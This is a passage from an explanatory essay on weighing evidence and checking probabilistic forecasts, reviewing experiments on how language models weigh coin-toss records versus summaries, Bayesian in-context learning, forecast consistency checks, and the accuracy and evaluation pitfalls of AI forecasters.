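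After the five green draws, Jacob's sum goes back up to 0.028, because he is now evenly divided between an urn with one blue ball and an urn with two. He has seen twice as many draws as before, so the weight of his evidence, in Keynes's sense, has grown, but his confidence is more spread out. The measure also works only when the evidence bears on a proposition through its chance. Whether a patient has a disease is already settled, so on Lewis's view the only possible chances are 1 and 0. The sum is then c × (1 − c), where c is the credence that she has it, so it depends only on the balance of the evidence.

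### How to weigh a model's evidence in tosses

If a coin's tosses are independent, their order doesn't matter for estimating its chance of heads. A list of all 64 tosses and the sentence "there were 45 heads and 19 tails" are therefore the same evidence about that chance. *Same Answer, Different Future*, by Weihan Li, Junhao Wu and two colleagues, tests whether language models treat them as the same.

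They told each model that a coin had an unknown, fixed chance of heads and gave it either a record or a summary of the counts. Then they read its estimate of that chance in two ways. The next-toss question asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, and the expected-count question asked how many heads to expect in the next 100. An ideal observer would give the same number for both. They also read the estimate with 16 new tosses added to the prompt, of which a quarter or three quarters were heads, and fitted the results to the formula

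p = c + aπ + Sκ

Here p is the estimate after the new tosses, π is the proportion of heads in the old evidence, κ is the proportion in the new evidence, and c is a constant. The slope a measures how much the old evidence still affects the estimate. The slope S measures how much the new tosses affect it. If there are m new tosses, the weight of the old evidence is

w = m × a / S

The quantity w is the number of new tosses that the old evidence is worth. For someone with Mira's prior who has seen 64 tosses and then 16 more, a is 64/82, or 0.78, and S is 16/82, or 0.20, so w is 64. If a model had slopes of 0.56 and 0.32 instead, w would be 28, and the model would be giving each old toss less than half the weight of each new one.

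Using a ratio lets the measure separate a cautious way of stating numbers from a wrong view of the evidence. A model that moved every estimate halfway towards 50% would halve both slopes and still get a weight of 64. But its estimates would fit the evidence badly, so a correct weight doesn't guarantee a correct probability.

A model that gives its earlier evidence the wrong weight will update by the wrong amount when the evidence changes. Suppose a model is told that a coin landed heads in 45 of 64 tosses, and it correctly puts the probability of heads at 70%. If the next 16 tosses include only 4 heads, its estimate should fall to 61%. A model that treats the first 64 tosses as if they were 25 will drop too far, to about 53%, and one that treats them as if they were 151 will drop too little, to about 66%.

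### What 64 tosses were worth

The experiment covered nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 8 to 397 billion parameters. For the next-toss question, 64 tosses had these weights when the models answered without reasoning first:

| Model | As a record | As a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24 | 13 |
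| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 |

Asking for an expected count changed many of these figures, although it added no evidence. Qwen3-32B then gave a summary of 64 tosses the weight of 128 tosses, Qwen3.8-27B gave it the weight of 151, and Qwen3.5-397B only 9. Across both questions, the models gave 64 tosses presented as a record the weight of 20 to 53 tosses, and the same tosses presented as a summary the weight of 9 to 151. These weights were off by an average factor of 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest, so the larger models were no more accurate. On the next-toss question, the largest models gave a record and its summary about equal weight, but they gave both too little.

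Some of these weights are averages over very different answers. After a summary and 16 new tosses, Qwen3-235B repeated the old proportion in 74% of its answers to the expected-count question, which ignores the new tosses. Its other answers used them in various ways. The resulting weight of 100 correctly describes the average change in its answers, but may not describe any one answer.

Li, Wu and colleagues also compared records and summaries more directly, without the formula. They took records and summaries of 64 tosses for which a model's next-toss estimates agreed to within two percentage points, then added the same 16 tosses to both. Among the six models with up to 32 billion parameters, four had estimates that moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. Qwen3.8-27B's estimates moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. Only Qwen3-32B's estimates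 moved about equally far, and it still responded differently to the two forms when asked for the expected count.

In the three smallest models, the number of tosses in a summary mattered much less than it should have. When the stated total rose from 8 to 64, the summary's weight should have grown eightfold, but it changed by a factor of between 0.7 and 3.5. The layout of the prompt had a large effect. After a 64-toss record, Llama's next-token probability for heads should have responded to 16 new tosses with a slope of 0.20. The slope was 0.36 when the new tosses were on a new line and zero when they continued the line of the record.

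Llama's estimate for the expected-count question also shows that resilience can be high when weight is low. Before Llama had seen any tosses, its estimate was as resistant to new ones as if it were already based on 887 tosses.

### Why writing down the counts helps

Li, Wu and colleagues propose that these models make a new estimate from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a tally of their evidence. The weight of a model's belief therefore depends on what it recovers from the text. From a summary, a model can pick up the proportion of heads and neglect the total number of flips. A different question can lead it to reread the text differently.

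They tested this by hiding the first 48 of 64 tosses from Llama when it processed the text after the record. Llama had already processed the later tosses with access to the first 48, so if it had carried a tally forward, hiding those 48 should have made little difference. But the record's effect on Llama's prediction fell to 34% of what it had been, and its weight to 29%.

If this explanation is right, a model should also do better when it writes the counts down before answering, and three models did. When Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B answered the next-toss question without reasoning, a 64-toss record was worth 17 to 30 tosses and a summary of that record was worth 16 to 107. With reasoning, both forms were worth 58 to 67. In nearly all the written reasoning, the models added the old and new counts and calculated a proportion from the total.

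But counting was slow and unreliable. Depending on the model, a record plus new tosses typically took 1,926 to 11,149 tokens, more than twice as many as a summary. With a 64-toss record, the models' answers matched the correct total in 64% to 79% of cases, compared with 94% to 99% with its summary. When Qwen3.8-27B miscounted in a way that changed the answer, its answer followed the wrong count in 179 of 183 cases. Those answers relied on evidence with about the right weight but the wrong balance.

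Three proprietary models came closer to 64 than most of the open ones:

| Model | 64 tosses as a record | 64 tosses as a summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 67–72 | 39–49 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 58–59 | 59–64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 66 |

Claude always has reasoning switched on, and it used reasoning on 98% of the prompts. The researchers switched reasoning off for the other two models, though Gemini still used some on 5% of the prompts. Nobody outside the companies knows what else happens before these models reply, so the results don't establish whether the models keep a tally or just do the arithmetic. The results do show that not all language models fail in the ways the open models did. The two tables aren't strictly comparable, because the proprietary models received the question in a different position in the prompt, and moving it changed the weights in the open models that Li, Wu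 and colleagues tried.

### Beliefs with no tosses behind them

A model can also get a probability from a source's report. Some prompts included a source's statement of the coin's chance of heads, along with how often the source's past reports had been accurate, either 95% or 55% of the time. There is no fixed number of tosses that such a report should count as.

Suppose a source that is 95% accurate says that the chance of heads is 25%, and an observer thinks the source is either right or useless. If 4 of the next 16 tosses are heads, she becomes 99% confident that the source was right. If 12 are heads, her confidence in the source falls from 95% to about 1%, and she should be 72% confident of heads on the next toss.

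For the rates stated in the experiment, the formula for w gives this observer a weight of about 2 tosses for the 95% source and about 0 for the 55% one. The proprietary models gave such reports a weight of 0.7 to 2.1, which is about right on this view of the source. Qwen3-8B's weight was 288 on the expected-count question, and Llama didn't revise the stated rate at all. When the prompt instead told a model to *assume* a probability, no model revised it on the expected-count question. This was reasonable, because an assumption made for a task isn't a claim that tosses could refute.

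Li, Wu and colleagues also changed models' beliefs by steering, which means adding a pattern to a model's internal activity. They took the average difference in activity between records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads, then added it once, at the end of a record of 16 tosses. In Llama and Qwen3-8B, this shifted the predicted next toss about as much as a real difference between records would, or somewhat more, but the steered belief carried less weight against new evidence than one based on 16 real tosses. After 16 new tosses, Llama kept at most 12% of the steered shift, compared with 42% of the shift from a real record. Qwen3-8B kept at most 24%, compared with 43%. The steered shift survived when they added a passage about a town library instead of new tosses.

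Unlike the other two models, Qwen3.8-27B kept 34% to 61% of the shift after 16 tosses, more than the 29% it kept from a real record. This could be because three quarters of its layers carry a running state forward instead of drawing directly on earlier text, but it also belongs to a newer generation than the other two. The researchers also tried to add weight directly in Llama and Qwen3.8-27B by adding the difference in activity between 64-toss and 8-toss records. This didn't work in either model. It left an 8-toss record worth only 2 to 5 tosses, while a real 64-toss record was worth about 17 in Llama and 21 in Qwen3.8-27B.

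The results of these experiments may not generalize. Before testing the models with 27 and 32 billion parameters, the researchers wrote down seven predictions based on the smaller ones. The predictions held in 8 of the 14 cases the researchers could check. They were mostly right that the question and the form of the evidence would matter, but mostly wrong about exactly how.

Coin tosses are also an unusually simple case, because each toss is an equal, independent piece of evidence and anyone can calculate the right answer. A statement like "small museums usually open on Mondays" has no obvious equivalent in tosses, so we can't infer from the experiments how much weight models give to evidence of that kind.

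### Is learning from a prompt Bayesian?

Researchers already disagreed about whether models learn from a prompt in a Bayesian way. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) argued that they don't, from tests on models of the time such as Llama 2 and GPT-4. Their test relies on the rule that a prior is the probability-weighted average of its possible posteriors. For example, after seven heads in ten flips, Mira's 66.7% confidence in heads would rise to 69.2% with another head and fall to 61.5% with a tail, so on average it would stay the same.

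A model can invent coin tosses, add them to its prompt and predict again. On average, the invented tosses shouldn't change its prediction, because they contain no new information about the coin. Falck and colleagues found that predictions passed this test over short invented sequences but drifted over longer ones. They illustrate the danger with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a company used a model to fill in the other 50, the drift could change the trial's conclusion without any new data from patients.

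Imagined sequences of tosses could also reveal the weight of evidence behind a model's prediction without any new evidence. As Falck and colleagues point out, one prediction can't separate uncertainty about the coin's chance of heads, which more tosses would reduce, from the uncertainty that remains even when that chance is known. Long imagined sequences can separate the two. The proportion of heads in such sequences should vary with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points for a Bayesian who has seen one head in two tosses, and about 8 points for one who has seen 20 in 40. But if the model's predictions drift, this variation no longer measures its uncertainty about the coin.

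Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion with small open models. All the models initially favoured heads. Those not trained as assistants usually gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, whatever bias the prompt stated. Three example tosses were enough to improve the predictions considerably, but even 100 didn't make them fully match the coin's bias. The researchers attribute most of the error to bad priors rather than bad updating.

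Their results still point to a problem with weight. They used a coin that had a 75% chance of heads for 50 tosses and a 25% chance for the next 50. The rule that best matched the models' predictions discounts older tosses by multiplying the counts of heads and tails so far by a factor γ before each new toss. A factor of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. With a factor of 0.9, chosen here for illustration, a record of 64 tosses would carry about as much weight as 10 undiscounted tosses, and so would a record of 1,000.

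Discounting makes sense for a coin whose chance may change, as theirs did, but it wastes evidence about a coin with a fixed chance. It also makes the order of the tosses matter, which it wouldn't for a Bayesian who takes the tosses to be independent and the chance to be fixed. A model that discounts old tosses updates roughly like a Bayesian who suspects that the coin is changing, and it would fail tests designed for a Bayesian who knows that the chance is fixed. So the conclusions of Gupta and colleagues and Falck and colleagues conflict less than their titles suggest.

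Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), describe another way evidence can lose weight, in which each added example has less effect. In their account of Llama-3.1-8B and two other models of similar size, the log-odds of a belief grow with N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples in the prompt. A Bayesian's log-odds would grow in proportion to N if the examples were independent and equally strong. If α were 0.5, 100 examples would have only ten times the effect of one. Steering throughout the prompt adds a constant to the log-odds, much as a different prior would, unlike the one-time steering that new tosses erased in Llama and Qwen3-8B.

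In the coin test in *BayesBench* (2026), smaller models often stayed too close to 50% over 100 tosses, while larger ones often went too close to 0% or 100%. But the test told the models to "predict the next flip" and treated their probability of answering "heads" as their estimate of the coin's chance of landing heads. The best prediction for a coin known to land heads 75% of the time is heads every time. Some of the larger models' apparent overconfidence may therefore come from predicting the more likely side, as instructed.

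Chlon and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion in their title, *LLMs are Bayesian, in expectation, not in realization*. Li, Wu and colleagues group that paper with those of Falck and Gupta as comparisons of next-toss predictions with Bayes' rule. They object that such a prediction carries no information about the evidence behind it. This is true of a single prediction, since 50% can be correct after 2 tosses or 40. It is less true of a series of predictions, because the size of each change depends on the weight of the earlier evidence. Gupta and colleagues could detect the discounting from these changes.

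### How to say how much evidence there is

A speaker can add something to a stated probability to convey the weight of the evidence. The two forecasters from the beginning of this section could say:

| | After 1 head in 2 tosses | After 20 heads in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads on the next toss | 50% | 50% |
| Sample size | 2 tosses | 40 tosses |
| Range that contains the coin's chance with 95% probability | 9% to 91% | 35% to 65% |
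| Probability of heads if five tails follow | 22% | 45% |

A sample size is the most useful of these when the evidence consists of similar cases. It also lets a listener combine reports. Suppose one person has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses and another has seen 12 in 30 different tosses of the same coin. If they report only 70% and 40%, the listener may average the two and get 55%. With the sample sizes, she can work out that 19 of 40 tosses were heads, or 47.5%. She needs to know that the two people watched different tosses, because otherwise she could count some of the evidence twice.

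A range is compact, but the speaker has to explain what it is a range of. In the table, "35% to 65%" describes possible chances of heads, but the forecaster is still exactly 50% confident that the next toss will be heads. Someone with an imprecise credence might state the same range to mean that her evidence doesn't support any single number.

Many questions involve neither a sample nor a chance. A model asked about the museum could say "80%, because museums like this usually open on Mondays, but I haven't seen its opening hours, and its website would probably settle the question". This tells the user that the number is based on a general rule and would change a lot if she checked the website. If the model had just read the website, it could say that only a recent notice of closure would change its answer much.

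These additions help only if the listener uses them, and the listener may be another model. Some systems replace a long conversation with a summary to save space. A summary that gives only "heads about 70% of the time" omits how much evidence there was. Adding "in 64 tosses" keeps that information, but the total had little effect on the smallest models in the coin experiment. Li, Wu and colleagues warn that no constant correction would fix such summaries, because some models give them too much weight and others too little. A system is more likely to get the right result if it has the model calculate from the counts before answering.

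A model's account of its own evidence may also be wrong. Li, Wu and colleagues leave open whether a model can predict how far it will revise an estimate. But if a model predicts that five tails would lower its estimate to 45%, anyone can test that by adding five tails to the prompt.

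## How can a forecast of a one-off event be checked against its evidence?

With a coin, a critic can calculate the correct probability and compare it with the one a forecaster states. For most questions that people ask forecasters, nobody can calculate a correct probability, and each question resolves only once. Suppose a city council will soon vote on a tram line, and a model gives the line a 60% chance of being funded. The result of the vote won't show whether 60% fitted the evidence. What the critic can do is reconstruct the route from the evidence to the number and check each step:

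1. Fix the proposition. "The tram will go ahead" could refer to a vote, a contract or the first journey, so she uses "the council votes to fund the tram line by 31 December".
2. Fix the evidence base and its closing date. Here it is the record of past votes and two news reports, as of 1 December.
3. Choose a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases, and use its frequency as the prior.
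4. Assign a likelihood ratio to each report.
5. Find out whether the reports depend on each other.
6. Remove or reverse one item at a time and see whether the stated probability changes as it should.
7. Check the answers to related questions for coherence.

### The tram vote

Suppose councils have voted on 50 comparable plans and funded 10 of them. This base rate of 20% gives odds of 1 to 4. A newspaper then reports that most councillors privately support the line. Such reports came before 60% of the votes that succeeded and 20% of those that failed, so the likelihood ratio is 3. A television station reports the same thing. Its reports of this kind came before 40% of the successes and 20% of the failures, so the ratio is 2. If the two reports are independent, the odds become

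1/4 × 3 × 2 = 3/2

which is a probability of 60%. But if the station only repeated what it had read in the newspaper, its report adds nothing. The odds are then 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, or 43%. So the model's 60% fits the evidence on one reading and is 17 points too high on the other.

### One report or two?

"Independent" here means that, whichever way the vote goes, the newspaper's report doesn't make the station's report any more likely. If it does, the critic has to work out the second ratio given the first report:

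posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for the first report × ratio for the second given the first

Even a moderate chance of copying removes most of the second report's value. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the station repeats the newspaper, and that otherwise it does its own reporting. Once the newspaper has run the story, the probability that the station reports it too is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% if the vote will be yes and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% if it will be no. The ratio is about 1.17 instead of 2, and the final probability is 47%.

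The critic can check whether one outlet copied another by looking at whom each report cites, which came first, and whether they share a mistake. Some of this can be automated. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four search services returned about 150 prediction-market questions while the questions were still open, then had models forecast from the stored results. They merged near-duplicate results so that repeated coverage wouldn't count as extra evidence. But two articles that describe one press release in different words would probably not look like duplicates.

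Removing reports from the prompt reveals how the model itself treated them:

| Reports in the prompt | Correct if independent | Correct if the station copied |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| Newspaper only | 43% | 43% |
| Station only | 33% | 43% |
| Both | 60% | 43% |

If a model's forecast rises from 43% with the newspaper's report alone to 60% when the station's report is added, the model has counted the station's report as new evidence. The critic should run each version of the prompt several times, since answers to identical prompts vary.

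She can also reverse a report. Suppose the newspaper said most councillors *oppose* the line, and such a report is three times as likely before a no vote as before a yes vote. With no report from the station, the probability should fall from 20% to 8%. If the model's number rises instead, the model may be responding to any mention of the tram.

### Which past cases are similar?

The 20% base rate came from 50 comparable plans. Perhaps only 10 of these were in cities of a similar size, and councils funded 4 of them. The base rate would then be 40%, and the final probability would be 80% if the reports are independent and 67% if they aren't. The narrower class resembles this case more closely, but it includes only 10 votes, so one different result would have moved the rate by ten points.

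No rule determines which class is right. A critic can do the calculation with each class she considers reasonable and see which forecasts none of them supports. Here the four results run from 43% to 80%, so she can object to a forecast of 10% much more confidently than to one of 60%.

She also has to make sure that the reference class doesn't already include the evidence. In the tram example, newspapers reported majority support before 6 of the 10 successes and 8 of the 40 failures. If she takes those 14 votes as her class, the base rate is 6/14, or 43%. Multiplying the odds by 3 would then count the newspaper's report twice and give 69%.

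AI forecasters can look up many more base rates than a person has time for. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes this as their main advantage over people. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in the Ethiopian election board's files. Having more base rates makes it easier to see how much a forecast depends on the choice of reference class, but someone still has to choose which class to use.

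### Coherence across related questions

Besides comparing the model's probabilities for a claim and its negation, the critic can compare its probabilities for different dates. If the model gives funding by 31 December a 60% chance, it should give funding by the following June at least 60%. Conditional questions test more of its reasoning. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that the mayor backs the line. It gives funding an 80% chance if she does and a 30% chance if she doesn't. Its overall probability of funding should then be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%.

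Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran ten checks of this kind on models of that time. For each check, they built 500 sets of related questions, 200 from prediction sites and 300 from news articles, and put each question to the model separately. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. A set failed if this profit was at least about what the trader could make from a model that gave 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation. This measure gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. Probabilities of 89% for a claim and 1% for its negation also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they would give the trader more than five times the profit.

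The reasoning model o1-mini failed often:

| What the numbers should satisfy | Failures, prediction sites | Failures, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| A reworded question gets the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| A claim is no more probable than what it implies | 27% | 18% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| Averaging over B and not-B gives back P(A) | 47% | 45% |

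More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was strongest for the multiplication rule in the fourth row (0.92 on questions from prediction sites and 0.71 on those from news articles). For negation, it was 0.60 on the prediction-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Consistency and accuracy may be correlated simply because better models do better at both. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the checks in the first, second and last rows. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to satisfy particular checks, neither its accuracy nor its results on other checks reliably improved.

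Newer systems still give inconsistent forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with a search tool. When it forecast both a claim and its negation, the squared gap between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities averaged 0.047, equivalent to a gap of about 22 percentage points on every pair. Making the smallest changes needed for consistency improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model that reconciled the forecasts without special training also removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. The best method was to train a small model to revise related forecasts together using the reasoning behind them all, which improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

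A model's reasoning can show how to correct inconsistent forecasts. Suppose that, for the tram vote, a model gives 60% to funding in one answer and 60% to no funding in a second. If the second answer relied on an article about another city's tram, the right correction is to discard that answer and keep the first, rather than split the difference and give funding 50%.

Conditional checks are harder to interpret because a model may misunderstand the question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, though experts there expected gradual improvement.

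### Revisions after news

A real news story has no exact likelihood ratio, so researchers have used human forecasters' revisions as the standard. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) built a test called EvolveCast from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one probability. They treated each new user comment as a sign that something might have happened and matched it to a recent news article. For 1,613 pairs of questions and articles, they asked six small models for a forecast with and without the news and compared the difference with the change in the crowd's forecast.

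The models' stated confidence agreed with the crowd on whether the forecast should rise, fall or stay the same in only 22% to 35% of cases. Choosing at random among the three would have given 33%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that models "often track the correct update direction". The best model reached 49% when asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all.

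The standard was probably too strict. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, but any change in the crowd's forecast counted as a change, so a model that stayed at 6 while the crowd moved from 60% to 62% got the case wrong. The crowd had also learned other things between when the question opened and when the article was published, while the model saw only one item of news. Giving the models all the matched news should have reduced this problem, but the two larger models tested this way then agreed with the crowd slightly less often. They seem to have handled several pieces of news badly, though the test can't show how far any one story should have moved them.

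Tao and colleagues compared models' forecast revisions with changes in market prices. Without access to its earlier forecasts, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its probability by an average of 8.4 points from one collection of evidence to the next, and moved in the same direction as the market half the time. With its own notes from earlier rounds, it changed its probability by an average of 4.5 points and moved in the same direction as the market 59% of the time. But notes can also preserve a mistake. Before a decision by Norway's central bank in September 2026, all four models in the main comparison lowered their forecasts of a rate rise as their notes focused on softer inflation, while the market's probability went up and the bank then raised rates.

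### How accurate AI forecasters have become

An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported a similar result on the institute's own test. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.

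Both results need qualification. *Telling the Future* describes recent tournament successes as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in human superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Professional forecasters still beat the bots in a tournament that Metaculus ran from January to April 2026.

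Market prices are a harder standard. In a forum post, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) analysed 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, some of whose questions come with a market price. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none did better once Dominus corrected for running so many tests. In ForecastGym, the models couldn't see the price. These are their Brier scores on 144 settled questions, where 50% every time would score 0.25:

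| Forecaster | With search results | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | 0.260 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | 0.300 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | 0.258 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | 0.279 |
| Market price | 0.176 | – |

These are general-purpose models, and specialized systems may do better. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but among so many traders, some of the best returns will involve luck.

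Tao and colleagues also asked why the models trailed the market, and two of their cases show how a forecast's fit to the evidence differs from its accuracy. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. The search results included limits that allowed at most 226, yet three models gave probabilities of 43% to 60%, while the market gave 6%. The models' probabilities fitted the evidence badly, whatever the final count. The other question was whether an album would sell more than 50,000 units in its first week. Every projection in the search results was 46,000 or lower, so a low probability fitted them well, but the album sold 61,000.

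They attribute nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading, in the cases where models trailed the market most. The judge was another run of Gemini that knew the outcomes, and knowing them may have made the missing facts look more obvious than they were beforehand.

### Leaked outcomes and copied prices

Suppose the tram forecast is meant to use only evidence that was public on 1 December. A researcher tests a model on the question in January, and the model gives a probability of 97% because its search tool found a report of the vote. That probability is accurate and fits the evidence the model had, but it is far too high for the evidence that was public on 1 December.

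Date filters don't reliably prevent this. Tao and colleagues repeated their searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, with filters meant to exclude later pages. Depending on the search service, the results practically stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions. Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.224 with results recorded before the event to 0.137 and 0.080 with filtered results from two of the services. Some pages had no date, and others kept an old date after someone added the outcome.

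With the search tool turned off, a model may still have the answer in its training data. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) notes that an event that was in the future for last year's models may be in the training data of this year's. The choice of questions can also reveal an answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of testing a model in 2025 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the model assumes the question already has an answer, it can infer that the answer is no.

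*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes checking for leaks by splitting a model's explanation into separate claims and dating each one. This can expose a leak that the explanation mentions, but not one that influenced the forecast without appearing in the explanation.

Market prices cause a similar problem. If the model finds a price of 58% for the tram vote and copies it, 58% may fit its evidence very well, because the price summarizes what many traders know. But the match isn't evidence that the model can work out a probability from the two news reports. A critic can test this by changing the price to 30% and leaving the reports alone, or by removing the price, as ForecastGym does. When a price is used as a benchmark, its date also matters. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares models that have no search tools to the last market price before their training data ends, so that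 traders don't have months of news the models haven't seen.

A forecaster can also get the best score on a test by gambling on one outcome. Paleka and colleagues describe a test in which many of the questions depend on the same election. Suppose the two candidates are equally likely to win, and every event in the test has a 90% chance if the first wins and 10% if the second does. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and scores 0.25. One who assumes that the first candidate will win says 90% each time, and can expect to score 0.09 if she is right about the election and 0.73 if she is wrong. Her average of 0.41 is much worse, but half the time she will probably beat every honest forecaster, even though her probabilities didn't fit her evidence.

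### Where the procedure runs out

One forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* is hard to check at almost every step. After five minutes of research, FutureSearch's AI forecaster gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States will fall by half by 2040. Its reasons included fifty years of failed vaccine research, a tight timetable for the project meant to achieve this, and people's reluctance to take precautions against a mild illness.

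Also according to the system, nobody routinely measures how many colds Americans catch, so it may never be clear whether the prediction came true. A base rate is also hard to find. If infections did not fall by half in any of the last three 14-year periods, Carnap's formula gives 20% with λ = 2, 7% with λ = 0.5 and 3% with λ = 0.2, so the estimate depends almost entirely on λ.

The obstacles aren't independent. If a vaccine, its timetable and public uptake each had a 40% chance of succeeding, multiplying those chances would give a 6% chance that all three succeed. But a cheap and very effective vaccine would make the other two more likely. If each of those had an 80% chance once the vaccine succeeded, the chance of all three would be 26%. There is no record of similar projects from which to estimate these figures.

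The last two steps of the procedure still work. The critic can add a report of a successful vaccine trial and check that the forecaster's probability rises. She can also ask for the probability of a fall of 25% or more, which must be at least as high as the probability of a fall of 50% or more. But a forecaster who said 3% or 20% could also pass both tests.
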